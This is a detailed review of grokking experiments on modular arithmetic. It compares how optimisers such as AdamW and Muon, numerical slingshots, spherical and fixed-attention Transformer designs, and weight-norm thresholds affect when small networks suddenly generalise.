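When Power and colleagues discovered grokking in 2022, they compared ways of training the same kind of Transformer. Within 100,000 steps, weight decay improved generalisation more than anything else they tried. In 2024, Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on addition modulo 97, with a limit of 1,800 steps. They tried eight versions: Adam at three learning rates, Adam with small batches, Adam with noise in the updates, Adam with noise in the weights, and AdamW with and without small batches. All eight fitted the training data within about 200 steps. Weight decay again helped most, although some runs without it generalised when the training fraction was high.

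This repeat is better evidence about regularisation than about optimisers, because all eight versions are forms of Adam. The 1,800-step limit also counts slow runs as failures. When trained on 30% of the table, the same team's Transformer only began to generalise around step 6,000, even with weight decay.

### SGD and AdamW at the same settings

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, compared AdamW with SGD without momentum. They trained a one-layer Transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. AdamW grokked on all five seeds, after an average of 1,760 steps. SGD did not memorise the training data on any seed. The SGD networks' squared weight norm fell to about 0.0001, whereas the AdamW networks had a squared norm of about 3,900 when they memorised the data.

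They conclude that grokking requires an optimiser that lets the network memorise the training data despite weight decay, and that AdamW does this by rescaling each weight's step. But using the same settings for AdamW and SGD doesn't make the comparison fair. Weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% a step under both, but only AdamW scales up small gradients, so a weight decay of 1 is far stronger relative to the loss under SGD.

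SGD's failure here is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform with a suitable weight decay, such as 0.001, at which Manir and Rupa's MLPs grokked reliably with momentum. SGD also failed in a smaller test by Truong and colleagues at the same learning rate and weight decay, but they noted that they had not tried momentum, longer training or a gradual rise in the learning rate.

Only some changes to the optimiser can make up for missing weight decay. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flat regions of the loss. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026), a one-layer Transformer learning addition modulo 113 grokked on all five seeds with weight decay. With SAM alone, it grokked on none, at any of five strengths. A lack of flatness can't explain the failure, because the loss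 curved at least 30 times less sharply at SAM's solutions than in the runs that grokked. The ⊥Grad optimiser, however, lets a Transformer generalise without weight decay.

### How Muon updates a matrix

AdamW treats a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, treats it as a matrix, using the fact that any matrix B has a singular value decomposition:

B = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, and the columns of U are the matching directions in its output. Σ contains the singular values, which give the strength of each match. If G is the gradient and B the running sum of past gradients, one Muon step is

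B ← μB + G

O = UVᵀ

W ← W − ηγO

The middle line, called orthogonalisation, replaces every singular value with 1. Suppose B has singular values of 10 and 0.1. Ordinary momentum would move the weights a hundred times as far along the first direction as along the second, but Muon moves them equally far along both. The factor γ is the larger of 1 and the square root of the ratio of the matrix's outputs to its inputs.

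Muon approximates UVᵀ without computing the full decomposition. It divides B by its overall size to get X, and then repeats

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

usually five times. Each round leaves the directions alone and turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, give the coefficients as 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315. With these, singular values of 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.34 and 0.034 after one round, still tenfold apart. After five rounds they are 0.71 and 0.70.

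The length of a Muon step hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so the weights can keep moving when the training loss has almost stopped changing. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) showed this in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* with an exact, momentum-free version of the update. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, a window they chose in advance, the training loss varied by less than 8% in all 20 runs, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. They point out that a fixed step length doesn't by itself make the movement useful.

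In practice, Muon trains only the matrices inside the network. AdamW still trains the embeddings and the output layer, so a "Muon" run uses both optimisers.

### Is Muon faster?

In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) compared the optimisers AdamW and Muon. They trained a Transformer on modular arithmetic, greatest common divisors and the parity of ten-bit numbers, using three versions of the softmax. AdamW took an average of 153 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach 95% test accuracy, and Muon took 103.

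The difference is statistically significant, but these averages pool all the tasks and softmax versions. The paper gives no learning rates, so it is hard to tell whether both optimisers had suitable ones. For addition and division, the training set was 80% of the table. Hu and colleagues found that when they trained on 75% of the addition table, test accuracy rose almost as fast as training accuracy. Some of Muon's lead may therefore come from faster ordinary learning rather than a shorter grokking delay.

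Tveit and colleagues credited both orthogonalisation and Muon's control over the size of its updates. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tried to separate these by switching orthogonalisation and the factor γ on and off. The network was a one-layer Transformer trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and five seeds. The table shows the average step at which test accuracy first reached 95%:

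| | Orthogonalised | Not orthogonalised |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled by γ | 1,856 ± 118 (full Muon) | 3,088 ± 1,107 |
| Not scaled | 1,744 ± 113 | not run |

AdamW took 2,372 ± 360 steps. Orthogonalisation without scaling was significantly faster than AdamW (p = 0.01) and about as fast as full Muon. Scaling without orthogonalisation was no faster than AdamW, and its timing varied widely. Wang attributes Muon's speed to orthogonalisation.

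One of the four combinations is missing because AdamW replaced the version with neither ingredient. More orthogonalisation isn't always faster. Training reached 95% after 1,544 steps with one round of the approximation, 2,000 with three and 1,856 with the usual five.

The learning rate made a much larger difference than the optimiser. Wang's sweep used four seeds per setting:

| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
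|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 6,750 (3 of 4 seeds) | 2,381 | 838 |
| Full Muon | 5,481 | 1,856 | 881 |
| Orthogonalisation only | 5,925 | 1,738 | 731 |
| Scaling only | 4,775 (1 of 4 seeds) | 3,319 | 938 |

Raising the learning rate tenfold made AdamW about eight times as fast. At the highest rate tested, the slowest version took only 28% longer than the fastest, and AdamW was slightly ahead of full Muon. Every version was fastest at that rate, so the sweep may not have reached the best rate for any of them.

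On subtraction, full Muon was slower than AdamW. It took 8,925 steps on the four of five seeds that grokked, compared with 5,850 for AdamW on all five. Removing the scaling factor γ helped, but orthogonalisation alone still took 6,230 steps with the usual five rounds. Only the single-round version beat AdamW, at 5,040 steps. Wang blames γ for Muon's slower result and says that the versions without it beat AdamW, but orthogonalisation gave no clear advantage on subtraction.

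### Momentum without orthogonalisation

Wang's scaling-only version omits orthogonalisation, so its update is SGD with momentum, multiplied by a constant for each matrix. AdamW still trained the embeddings and output layer, but a Transformer can evidently grok without an adaptive optimiser for its attention and MLP matrices.

Muon without orthogonalisation may need a higher learning rate. Janati and colleagues removed both orthogonalisation and the division by the momentum's overall size, and the network then learned only at rates of 0.3 or 1.0. Their version averages past gradients instead of summing them, which makes the momentum about 20 times smaller. A rate of 0.3 therefore corresponds to about 0.015 in Wang's formula, five times the highest rate Wang tried. At 0.3, the network grokked after 3,100 steps in three runs, which differed in hardware or numerical precision. Muon with orthogonalisation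 took about 5,400 steps at the setting the team chose for it.

This evidence comes from a handful of runs, all of which later failed when the loss became non-finite, but it still casts doubt on Wang's conclusion. Orthogonalisation may be responsible for the effect only at learning rates too low for ordinary momentum.

### Muon against a tuned AdamW

Janati and colleagues also ran a separate sweep of settings for each optimiser, using a one-layer Transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. All nine Muon settings grokked within 100,000 steps, compared with seven of eleven AdamW settings. At the chosen settings, the median time to grok over five seeds was 5,400 steps for Muon and 8,300 for AdamW, but they had chosen Muon's setting for speed and AdamW's for stability. The fastest single runs in the two sweeps were closer, at 5,400 steps for Muon and 6,300 for AdamW, though that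 AdamW setting failed on three of five seeds in a repeat.

Weight decay had a larger effect. At a learning rate of 0.001, raising AdamW's weight decay from 1 to 3 cut the time from 52,500 steps to 8,200. Under Muon, a weight decay of 0.1 was fastest at all three learning rates, and both 0.03 and 0.3 were slower, by up to a factor of three. These are single runs, but they suggest that increasing weight decay stops helping Muon at a fairly low value.

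Muon's lead was larger on harder problems. When trained on only 20% of the table, Muon grokked after 15,100 steps, while AdamW did not grok within 100,000. With four layers, Muon took 52,600 steps, while AdamW failed to hold 95% test accuracy for five checks in a row within 300,000 steps. Some of this gap may come from AdamW settings that no longer suited the task, because AdamW responded strongly to weight decay in the sweep.

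Plain Muon also fails at 24 layers. In *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, Shirodkar (2026) found that the network grokked on none of eleven seeds with it, but on ten with a modified version. The modified version treats networks alike if their weights differ only in ways that leave the output the same, such as rotating an attention head's query and key matrices together. With the architecture unchanged, the choice of optimiser determined whether the network grokked at all.

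### A different solution

The optimiser also affects which solution the network finds. Wang measured the spectral norm (largest singular value) of the weight matrices at the moment of grokking. It was 5.5 under full Muon, 6.2 with orthogonalisation only, 11.0 with scaling only and 15.9 under AdamW. AdamW also concentrated the embeddings' energy in a few Fourier frequencies, as in the standard Fourier solution, while Muon spread it almost evenly across all frequencies.

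An even spectrum could be left over from the random initial embeddings. Wang rejects this because the embeddings had changed by about 100% of their initial size under every optimiser. But weight decay would also produce a change of about 100% if it shrank the initial embeddings almost to zero, and the shrunken embeddings would still have an even spectrum.

Janati and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measured the activations just before the output layer instead of the embeddings. They treated each activation as a function of both inputs and counted how many pairs of waves it effectively contained. In matched runs, the count was 326 under Muon and 5 under AdamW. Waves that depend only on the sum a + b accounted for 28% of the power under Muon and 91% under AdamW. When they removed orthogonalisation and the division by B's size, the count fell to 4, so one or both of those operations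 cause the spread across many pairs of waves.

The choice of optimiser, rather than attention, may entirely explain why Manir and Rupa's Transformer had more concentrated embeddings than their MLPs. They suggest that attention was the cause, but they trained one network with AdamW and the other with SGD, and changing the optimiser can spread out the spectrum of a single Transformer.

### Does the solution last?

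Wang also recorded when test accuracy reached 95% and stayed there until the end of training. In the main experiment, full Muon never fell below 95% after first reaching it, while AdamW stayed there only from step 4,488 on average. Wang concludes that orthogonalisation makes the solution more durable. But in the learning-rate sweep, at the same rate of 0.001, Muon first reached 95% at step 1,856 and held it only from step 4,744. The result may depend on how long training lasts, since a short run can end before accuracy collapses.

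Janati and colleagues followed training for much longer and found the opposite ranking. Over 100,000 steps, Muon's test accuracy fell below 95% at 137 to 321 of the regular checks on each of five seeds, with a low of 16%. AdamW's fell below 95% at only one or two checks, on four of the five seeds.

The two studies used similar networks, each with one layer, a width of 128 and four attention heads. Janati and colleagues used a larger modulus, a smaller training fraction and no normalisation layers, and chose a learning rate of 0.03 for Muon, thirty times Wang's main value. The learning rate alone doesn't explain the collapses, because all nine Muon settings lost accuracy after grokking, including those at 0.003. Four of AdamW's seven successful settings also collapsed, and the collapses grew worse as the learning rate rose.

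The team saved five networks just before and just after the update that made them collapse, then swapped layers between the two versions. The networks still worked with the old output layer and the new hidden layers, but failed when the new output layer was combined with the old hidden layers. AdamW trains the output layer in these "Muon" runs, so the harmful update came from AdamW. The hidden layers had kept most of what they had learned. When the team fitted new output layers using only training examples, test accuracy returned to at least 98.2% in the collapsed states they tested.

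The underlying problem was largely numerical. When the team switched to a more accurate calculation of the cross-entropy at step 6,000, none of five runs collapsed by step 100,000. When they instead cut Muon's learning rate tenfold, all five collapsed. But four further runs with normalisation layers collapsed even with the more accurate calculation, this time through updates to the embeddings.

### Slingshots

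Similar numerical errors cause slingshots, which Thilak and colleagues described in 2022. Long after a network has fitted its training data, the weights of its output layer grow rapidly, the training loss jumps, the network recovers, and the cycle repeats. At first, researchers saw this as a property of adaptive optimisers such as Adam. Hu and colleagues trained on all their data at once partly to make slingshots less common.

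Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, trace the spikes to rounding. They start from softmax collapse, which removes the gradient for the correct answer's score but leaves tiny ones for the wrong answers. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the scores add up to zero, so they cannot shift every answer's output weights in the same direction. After softmax collapse, they add up to a small positive number ε. For K possible answers, each step of gradient descent then changes the average output weights W̄ by

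ΔW̄ = −(ηε/K)·h̄

where h̄ is the network's average activation just before the output layer. The change in W̄ in turn pushes h̄ further in the opposite direction. Each makes the other grow, and the growth is roughly exponential as long as ε shrinks slowly.

Eventually, the growth narrows the lead of the correct answer on some training examples, and those examples produce a gradient again. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, which has been close to zero, so even a small gradient can produce a large step. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the average gradient jumps from 0.000000003 to 0.00000012, and Adam's step for a single weight grows to about 0.0004, around 40 times the usual size. They observed steps of the same size at a real spike. With so many weights moving that far at once, the network's predictions become almost random.

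Experiments strongly support this account. Calculating only the loss with 64-bit numbers, while keeping the weights in 32-bit form, removed the spikes, as did a correction that forced the gradients to add up to zero. Liu and colleagues also switched from Adam to plain gradient descent after the loss had reached zero, using a learning rate of 100,000 to imitate Adam's enlarged steps. A spike came at about the same time, but the network never recovered. Spikes therefore require very large steps, which Adam produces automatically but SGD at an ordinary learning rate does not.

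Architecture also affects whether slingshots occur. On a standard set of small photographs, they occurred in all 20 runs with an MLP, two versions of a convolutional network and an image Transformer. None occurred in ResNet18, a convolutional network with residual connections, where ε shrank too quickly for the growth to build up.

Slingshots may help networks grok without weight decay. Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer on division modulo 97 using Adam with no weight decay. Test accuracy rose in steps, one with each spike, and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. This timing suggests that the spikes caused the gains, but doesn't prove it. Liu and colleagues suggest that each spike moves the network out of a solution where learning has stalled. For comparison, they cite an estimate that plain gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy and no weight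 decay. Slingshots might also have contributed to Power and colleagues' division run, which had no weight decay either.

Manir and Rupa attributed the scattered delays of their Transformers to slingshots. This explanation is harder to defend because those networks had strong weight decay, which earlier studies found to suppress slingshots by limiting how large the scores can grow. Repeating the runs with a 64-bit loss would test the idea, since the scatter should shrink if slingshots cause it.

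## Can a change of architecture alone remove the delay?

On modular addition, a change of architecture alone can remove almost all of the delay. A Transformer whose internal vectors all have the same fixed length learned addition modulo 113 with hardly any delay. A standard Transformer with the same optimiser, data, learning rate and weight decay took more than 20 times as long. This is the strongest evidence against Manir and Rupa's claim that architecture is not a main determinant of grokking, which they based on a comparison of two ordinary designs.

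### A Transformer confined to a sphere

Each token in a Transformer has a vector that every layer reads and adds to. The Fourier solution stores a number as an angle, so it needs only the direction of this vector. The vector's length gives the network another way to fit the training data, and it also lets the network lower its loss just by scaling up its scores. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, took this freedom away with an operation that divides a vector by its length:

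Π(x) = x / ‖x‖

With h as a token's vector, one layer of the spherical Transformer computes

h ← Π(h)

h ← Π(h + Attention(h))

h ← Π(h + MLP(h))

and the score for each candidate answer c is

score(c) = τ · Π(h) · Π(w_c)

where w_c holds the output weights for c and τ is a temperature fixed at 10. The product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so every score lies between −10 and 10, however large the weights grow.

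The limit on the scores helps to prevent softmax collapse, which sets in when the correct answer's score leads the others by about 16. If the output weights for the 113 answers point as far apart as possible, that lead can reach only about 10.1. The spherical network can therefore keep learning from its training examples without weight decay.

Yildirim trained one-layer networks on 30% of the addition table, using AdamW and ten seeds per setting. The standard network had layer normalisation and a weight decay of 1. The table shows the average number of steps before each network generalised:

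| Learning rate | Standard, λ = 1 | Spherical, λ = 1 | Spherical, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 54,160 ± 13,490 | 2,400 ± 353 | 2,480 ± 464 |
| 0.0006 | 7,800 ± 1,095 | 1,560 ± 853 | 820 ± 199 |

All of these runs generalised, and at each learning rate the slowest spherical run generalised sooner than the fastest standard one. The figures are measured from the start of training, so they are not delays. But in the spherical network, training and test accuracy rose together, so there was almost no delay.

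The spherical network seems to reach the usual kind of solution sooner. When Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in the scores, both networks still got more than 99% of answers right.

### How large is the effect?

Raising the learning rate sixfold made the standard network grok about 7 times as fast. Switching to the spherical network without weight decay made grokking 22 times as fast at the lower learning rate and 10 times as fast at the higher one. By these figures, changing the architecture had a larger effect than raising the learning rate sixfold.

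However, the second comparison changes the weight decay as well as the architecture. When both networks had a weight decay of 1, the spherical network was 23 times as fast at the lower learning rate and 5 times as fast at the higher one. The effect of the architecture therefore depends heavily on the learning rate.

Two learning rates are too few to show how small the gap can get. The standard network may do best at some other rate, and Wang's AdamW runs on an easier version of the task were still getting faster as the rate rose to 0.003. If the trends in Yildirim's table continued to that rate, the standard network would need about 1,400 steps and the spherical one without weight decay about 300. This extrapolates from only two points, but it suggests that the spherical network's advantage could shrink to a factor of four or five.

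Yildirim didn't tune the standard network's weight decay either. Janati and colleagues did, with the same modulus and training fraction, and the fastest of their eleven AdamW settings took 6,300 steps. Their network had no normalisation layers, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that tuning alone would close the gap.

### Which part does the work?

The spherical design combines several changes. Hampton and colleagues separated them by switching four things on and off in every combination: unit-length vectors, normalised output weights, a score multiplier of 10, and weight decay. Their standard network had no layer normalisation. Each combination had ten seeds, a learning rate of 0.0006 and up to 50,000 steps. The table gives the average step at which test accuracy first exceeded 95%, for the runs that got there:

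| Output weights | Score multiplier | λ = 1, free length | λ = 1, unit length | λ = 0, free length | λ = 0, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10) | 4,500 | none | none |
| Free | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 | none | none |
| Normalised | 1 | 24,680 | 660 | none | 911 (9 of 10) |
| Normalised | 10 | 9,420 | 820 | none | 1,240 |

With weight decay, fixing the vectors' length made grokking 8 to 37 times as fast. Without weight decay, the network grokked only if it had both unit-length vectors and normalised output weights. Fixing only one still lets the scores grow without limit, which may be why the network needed both.

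The λ = 0 columns are direct evidence that architecture can decide whether a network groks. With the optimiser, data and weight decay unchanged, the two architectural changes together raised the number of successful seeds from none of ten to nine or ten. But weight decay also decided the outcome in most of the other rows, so which factor is decisive depends on the starting configuration. Once the architecture limits the size of everything that feeds the scores, weight decay has little further effect.

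Yildirim's multiplication experiment also suggests that normalising the output weights alone doesn't produce the full speed-up. Every network in the experiment had normalised output weights and a fixed temperature, but the standard network still took 28,220 steps to reach 95% test accuracy, compared with 2,320 for the spherical one at the same weight decay.

The two teams disagree about whether weight decay helps the full spherical network. At a learning rate of 0.0006 and a temperature of 10, Yildirim's network was faster without it (820 steps against 1,560), while Hampton and colleagues' was faster with it (820 against 1,240). Both results are statistically significant, so the disagreement probably comes from a difference in the set-ups that was unreported or seemed minor.

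The spherical network also works less well with more layers. Hampton and colleagues tested a version whose embeddings were initialised with sine and cosine waves, which makes it generalise slightly sooner. With two layers, it generalised after about 1,600 steps on average, compared with 18,400 for the standard network. But by step 50,000, only 20 of its 25 runs were still above 95%, compared with 23 of the 25 standard runs. With ten or more layers, it never generalised, while nearly all the standard networks did. Hampton and colleagues compared complete designs, so their results don't show which component caused the failures.

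### Attention with fixed weights

Yildirim's second change was to fix the attention weights so that a, b and the equals sign each counted for a third. All ten standard networks then reached 100% test accuracy, and Yildirim reports no sign of the usual delay. However, the paper gives no step counts for these runs, which also used a different value for one of AdamW's averaging constants.

Hampton and colleagues provide a clearer measurement. Their standard one-layer network, which learns its attention weights, generalised on only two of ten seeds, after about 44,000 steps. When the attention weights were fixed and equal, it generalised on all ten, after an average of 4,880 steps. The fixed-attention version still had a weight decay of 1 and no limit on the length of its vectors.

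Fixed attention probably helps by making the order of the inputs irrelevant, as summing the embeddings does in Manir and Rupa's MLP. In Hampton and colleagues' network, equal attention weights average the information from a and b, and the position of each number adds only a constant. The pairs (a, b) and (b, a) are then the same problem, so training on 30% of the table covers about 51% of the distinct problems.

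One could test this explanation by adding the mirrored pairs to the training set of a network with learned attention. If that network grokked just as quickly, the benefit would come from the extra information about the task rather than from simpler attention itself.

### Permutations of five objects

Yildirim also tried the spherical network on the composition of permutations. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, and the network has to work out the result of applying one rearrangement and then another. This task differs in structure from addition because the order usually matters.

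The networks trained on 30% of the 14,400 pairs for up to 100,000 steps. The learning rate was 0.001 because none had succeeded at the lower rates. The standard network generalised on 8 of 10 seeds, after an average of 39,900 steps. The spherical network generalised on none, with or without weight decay, although it fitted the training data perfectly. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

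Yildirim concludes that the spherical design helps only when it fits the task. Addition modulo 113 has a natural solution on circles, where length carries no information. Networks that learn permutations use structures with more dimensions, or sort the permutations into families called cosets. Yildirim argues that if the sphere were just a general aid to training, it should have helped on both tasks.

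The result shows that the benefit depends on the task, but the geometric explanation is incomplete. Rotation and reflection matrices can represent permutations, and within any one such representation all the matrices have the same overall size, so a fixed length doesn't obviously rule out this solution.

Subtraction is harder to explain this way. It has the same circular structure as addition, since a − b is a + (−b), yet Hampton and colleagues' spherical network generalised on only one of ten seeds. Order matters in subtraction, as it does in permutations, so 30% of the table covers only 30% of the distinct problems. The spherical network may therefore have had too little data.

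Its failure on addition modulo 59 supports the same conclusion. That table is much smaller, with about 1,040 training pairs, and none of the ten runs generalised. Their test accuracy averaged 30.0% at best, which is almost exactly what a network would get if it had memorised its training pairs and learned only that order doesn't matter. Hampton and colleagues ran no standard networks on subtraction or modulo 59, so it isn't clear that the sphere caused either failure. Repeating all three tasks with more training data would show whether the problem is the amount of data or the geometry.

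Fixed attention also lost its advantage on permutations. Standard networks with equal attention weights reached about 99% test accuracy, but no sooner than those with learned attention. This fits the idea that fixed attention speeds up learning on addition by building in the fact that order is irrelevant, which doesn't help on a task where order matters.

### Where layer normalisation goes

Layer normalisation is a looser constraint than the sphere. It changes a vector z to

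LN(z) = γ · (z − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

Training adjusts γ and β, so the network can partly undo the rescaling. Singh and colleagues placed this operation at different points in a one-layer Transformer learning addition modulo 113. They trained every version using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.

The network grokked fastest with layer normalisation only before the MLP. Normalising the inputs to both the MLP and attention was slower, and normalising only the inputs to attention was barely better than no normalisation. Singh and colleagues then normalised the different inputs to attention separately. Queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, while values carry the information that attention passes on. Normalising only the values sped up grokking considerably, but when only the queries and keys were normalised, the network did worse than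 with no normalisation and failed to generalise within 10,000 steps.

They think layer normalisation helps before the MLP because the MLP can otherwise memorise examples by relying on the length of its input. To check, they regularly measured the training loss with that input scaled to length 1, without training the network on this measurement. In the network without normalisation, this loss was high during memorisation and fell when the network grokked. The memorised answers evidently depended on length much more than the general solution did. Layer normalisation before the MLP removes most of the information about length from the start.

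Length plays a different role in queries and keys, where longer vectors produce larger attention scores and so more uneven weights. Singh and colleagues found that normalising queries and keys made attention concentrate on fewer tokens. This is likely because layer normalisation lengthens short vectors as well as shortening long ones. At a width of 128, it gives every vector a length of about 11 unless γ and β change it. Concentrated attention is a handicap in addition, which needs both numbers. The speed-up from fixed attention, where the weights are as even as possible, is also consistent with uneven attention being harmful.

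In Manir and Rupa's comparison, the Transformer already had layer normalisation before both attention and its MLP block, and the separate MLP already summed its two embeddings. Each network therefore had a feature that speeds up grokking in other experiments. Their similar delays show that two particular designs can perform alike, but not what happens without such features.

### Activation functions made for the task

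Another architectural change removed the delay in small MLPs without weight decay. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with a curve whose shape they learned from data. The curve typically had about 50 adjustable points joined by straight segments. They repeatedly trained a new network with the current curve, measured its error on examples held back from training, and adjusted the curve to reduce that error. They then froze the curve and trained networks from scratch with it.

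On addition modulo 27, an MLP with one hidden layer generalised about ten times as fast with a learned activation function as with ReLU. Teney and colleagues say that the learned functions "essentially eliminate grokking". The functions learned for modular addition looked like sine waves, with a frequency that varied between versions of the task. This makes sense, because the Fourier solution consists of waves, and a network with a wave-shaped activation function doesn't have to build them out of straight lines.

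Teney and colleagues used the same optimiser, loss and data for both activation functions and had tuned the training settings for ReLU, so this is a fairly clean test of architecture. But the learned activation function, unlike ReLU, already contains information about the task from the earlier rounds of training. The networks also trained on 80% of the table, far more than in most grokking experiments.

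An activation function learned on 22 arithmetic and permutation tasks at once gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU, so the benefit isn't limited to functions learned for a single task. However, removing the delay didn't guarantee a lasting solution. Some networks with learned activation functions lost test accuracy when training continued, whereas ReLU networks that had grokked kept theirs.

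### Does architecture just change the optimisation?

A defender of Manir and Rupa's claim could reply that normalisation affects grokking only by changing how the network trains. There is a sound mathematical basis for this. If a layer normalises its output, multiplying all its weights by a positive constant c makes no difference to what the network computes:

f(cθ) = f(θ)

But the size of the weights still affects how quickly they change direction. If the weights double in size, a step of the same length turns them only half as far. The gradient also halves, so under plain gradient descent they turn only a quarter as far. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) describes this with an effective learning rate, the step size that would have the same effect on weights of norm 1. It is approximately

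η / ‖θ‖² for gradient descent

η / ‖θ‖ for Adam

In a normalised network, weight decay also raises the effective learning rate as it shrinks the weights. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) controlled this rate directly by putting normalisation before each nonlinear function and rescaling the weights to their original size after each step. In a Transformer trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 117, they could bring on grokking at any point in training by raising the effective learning rate.

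This supports the reply, since changing the step size produced an effect that one might otherwise credit to the architecture. It gives weaker support to the idea that architecture doesn't matter, because normalisation made the step size controllable in this way.

The argument also covers only part of the spherical network. Scaling its embeddings and output weights together doesn't change the result, but scaling its attention and MLP weights does. Doubling the MLP's output changes the direction of h + MLP(h), so the final normalisation doesn't cancel it. Yildirim suggests that weight decay destabilises the spherical network by making the effective learning rate "explode". But at a learning rate of 0.0006 and a weight decay of 1, decay alone shrinks the weights by only 45% in 1,000 steps, which under AdamW would increase the effective rate less than twofold.

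The scale of the scores is a more serious confound. Hampton and colleagues varied only the temperature of a spherical network trained with weight decay. The network grokked after 580 steps at a temperature of 2, 5,480 at 50 and 7,422 at 100, where one of the ten runs failed. Changing a single constant in the output therefore altered the timing more than tenfold.

This makes it hard to compare the sphere with layer normalisation. A layer-normalised vector of width 128 is about 11 times as long as a unit vector, so at a temperature of 10 its scores can reach about 113. When Hampton and colleagues replaced the projection with layer normalisation, again without weight decay, none of the ten runs generalised. The larger scores might explain much of this failure. Hampton and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the effect of the sphere's geometry from that of output scale.

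The reply works less well for the other interventions. Fixed attention doesn't normalise anything or limit the scores, yet it made Hampton and colleagues' standard network grok about nine times as fast. Learned activation functions aren't a form of normalisation either. Layer normalisation speeds up grokking when applied before the MLP but harms it when applied to queries and keys, so the general claim that normalisation improves optimisation can't explain both results.

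### Can the two categories be separated?

To test whether architecture is responsible for a change in the delay, an experiment can change the optimiser or regularisation in the original network and check whether the result is the same. This test is more useful than asking whether the effect works through optimisation. Every architectural effect on the delay does so in one sense, because the delay is a property of training, and by that criterion no experiment could count in favour of architecture.

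When the delay comes from growth of the scores, a change of architecture can often remove it. Prieto and colleagues' ⊥Grad, which prevents this growth through the optimiser, also left almost no delay. The spherical network prevents a similar kind of growth through its architecture. Both may remove the same obstacle, so success with an architectural change doesn't show that optimisation is unimportant, or vice versa. Truong and colleagues similarly interpret the spherical result as support for their norm-separation law, which links the delay to how far the weight norm must fall.

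A constraint on length can even be a limiting case of regularisation. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, left the architecture alone and added a penalty to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + (λ/d) · (‖h‖ − √d)²

Here d is the number of entries in h, and λ is the strength of this penalty, not of weight decay. A small λ pulls the length of h weakly towards √d. As λ grows without limit, the length becomes fixed at √d, and training becomes equivalent to moving h on a sphere. The weak penalty is clearly regularisation and the fixed length looks like architecture, but no natural value of λ separates the two.

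In an MLP trained on half of the addition table modulo 97, the penalty brought grokking forward from step 15,540 to step 2,460. The slower runs used a weight decay of 0.1, which Tiwari and colleagues call strong but which is weak for AdamW. With 40% of the table, their penalised MLP took 6,680 steps to grok, while an MLP that Truong and colleagues trained on the same fraction took 1,420 with a weight decay of 2. So there is little evidence that the penalty is better than well-chosen weight decay. Tiwari and colleagues also give two different figures, 2,460 and 6,167, for what appears to be the same penalised network.

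A penalty and a fixed constraint can behave differently. Hampton and colleagues tried penalties that pulled vectors towards length 1, at eight strengths from 0.001 to 100. None of the 80 runs reached 95% test accuracy, although their fully spherical network succeeded on all ten seeds. The two designs also differed in their outputs, so this isn't a direct comparison of a penalty with a fixed constraint.

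The overlap between the categories is therefore mainly a problem for changes that control size. The architecture, the loss or the optimiser can each limit the size of weights, activations or scores, and in some cases the resulting training is mathematically the same. Holding attention fixed or changing the activation function, by contrast, alters which functions the network can easily compute, and no one has shown that a standard network with different optimiser settings would train in the same way.

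## Is there a weight norm at which networks grok?

If every network grokked once its weight norm had fallen to the same value, the case for regularisation would be very strong. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so it would set the time of the jump. Architecture could matter only by changing how far the norm has to fall or how quickly it falls. Manir and Rupa argue for a threshold of this kind, which they think depends on a network's width but not on its architecture, activation function or optimiser. (Width is itself an architectural choice, so even this version leaves architecture some role.)

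Later experiments contradict the idea that grokking requires a particular weight norm, because the networks grokked at whatever norm researchers held them to. But in networks without normalisation layers, the norm strongly affects how long grokking takes.

### The Omnigrok account

The idea goes back to *Omnigrok*, a 2022 paper in which Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark studied how loss varies with the weight norm. Training loss is high when the weights are very small and low at every larger norm, which gives an L-shaped curve. Test loss is low only over a middle range, which gives a U-shaped curve. A network that starts with large weights soon fits its training data at a norm where test loss is still high. Weight decay then slowly reduces the norm, while training loss stays low, until test loss is low too and test accuracy jumps. As Prieto and colleagues describe the claim, the norm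 has to lie in a narrow "Goldilocks" range.

This explained why stronger weight decay makes networks grok sooner, and why networks that normally generalise promptly on ordinary image tasks grok instead when their initial weights are made larger. The explanation would hold even if the range of weight norms differed between architectures. A shared range would support the thesis, but that is a further claim.

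### Six measurements at the jump

Manir and Rupa measured the weight norm every 2,000 steps in six runs, each with a single seed, and recorded its value when the network grokked. They used the root-mean-square norm, which is the square root of the average squared weight. The five networks of width 512 grokked at a norm of 0.0219 ± 0.0032, and the network of width 256 grokked at 0.0695.

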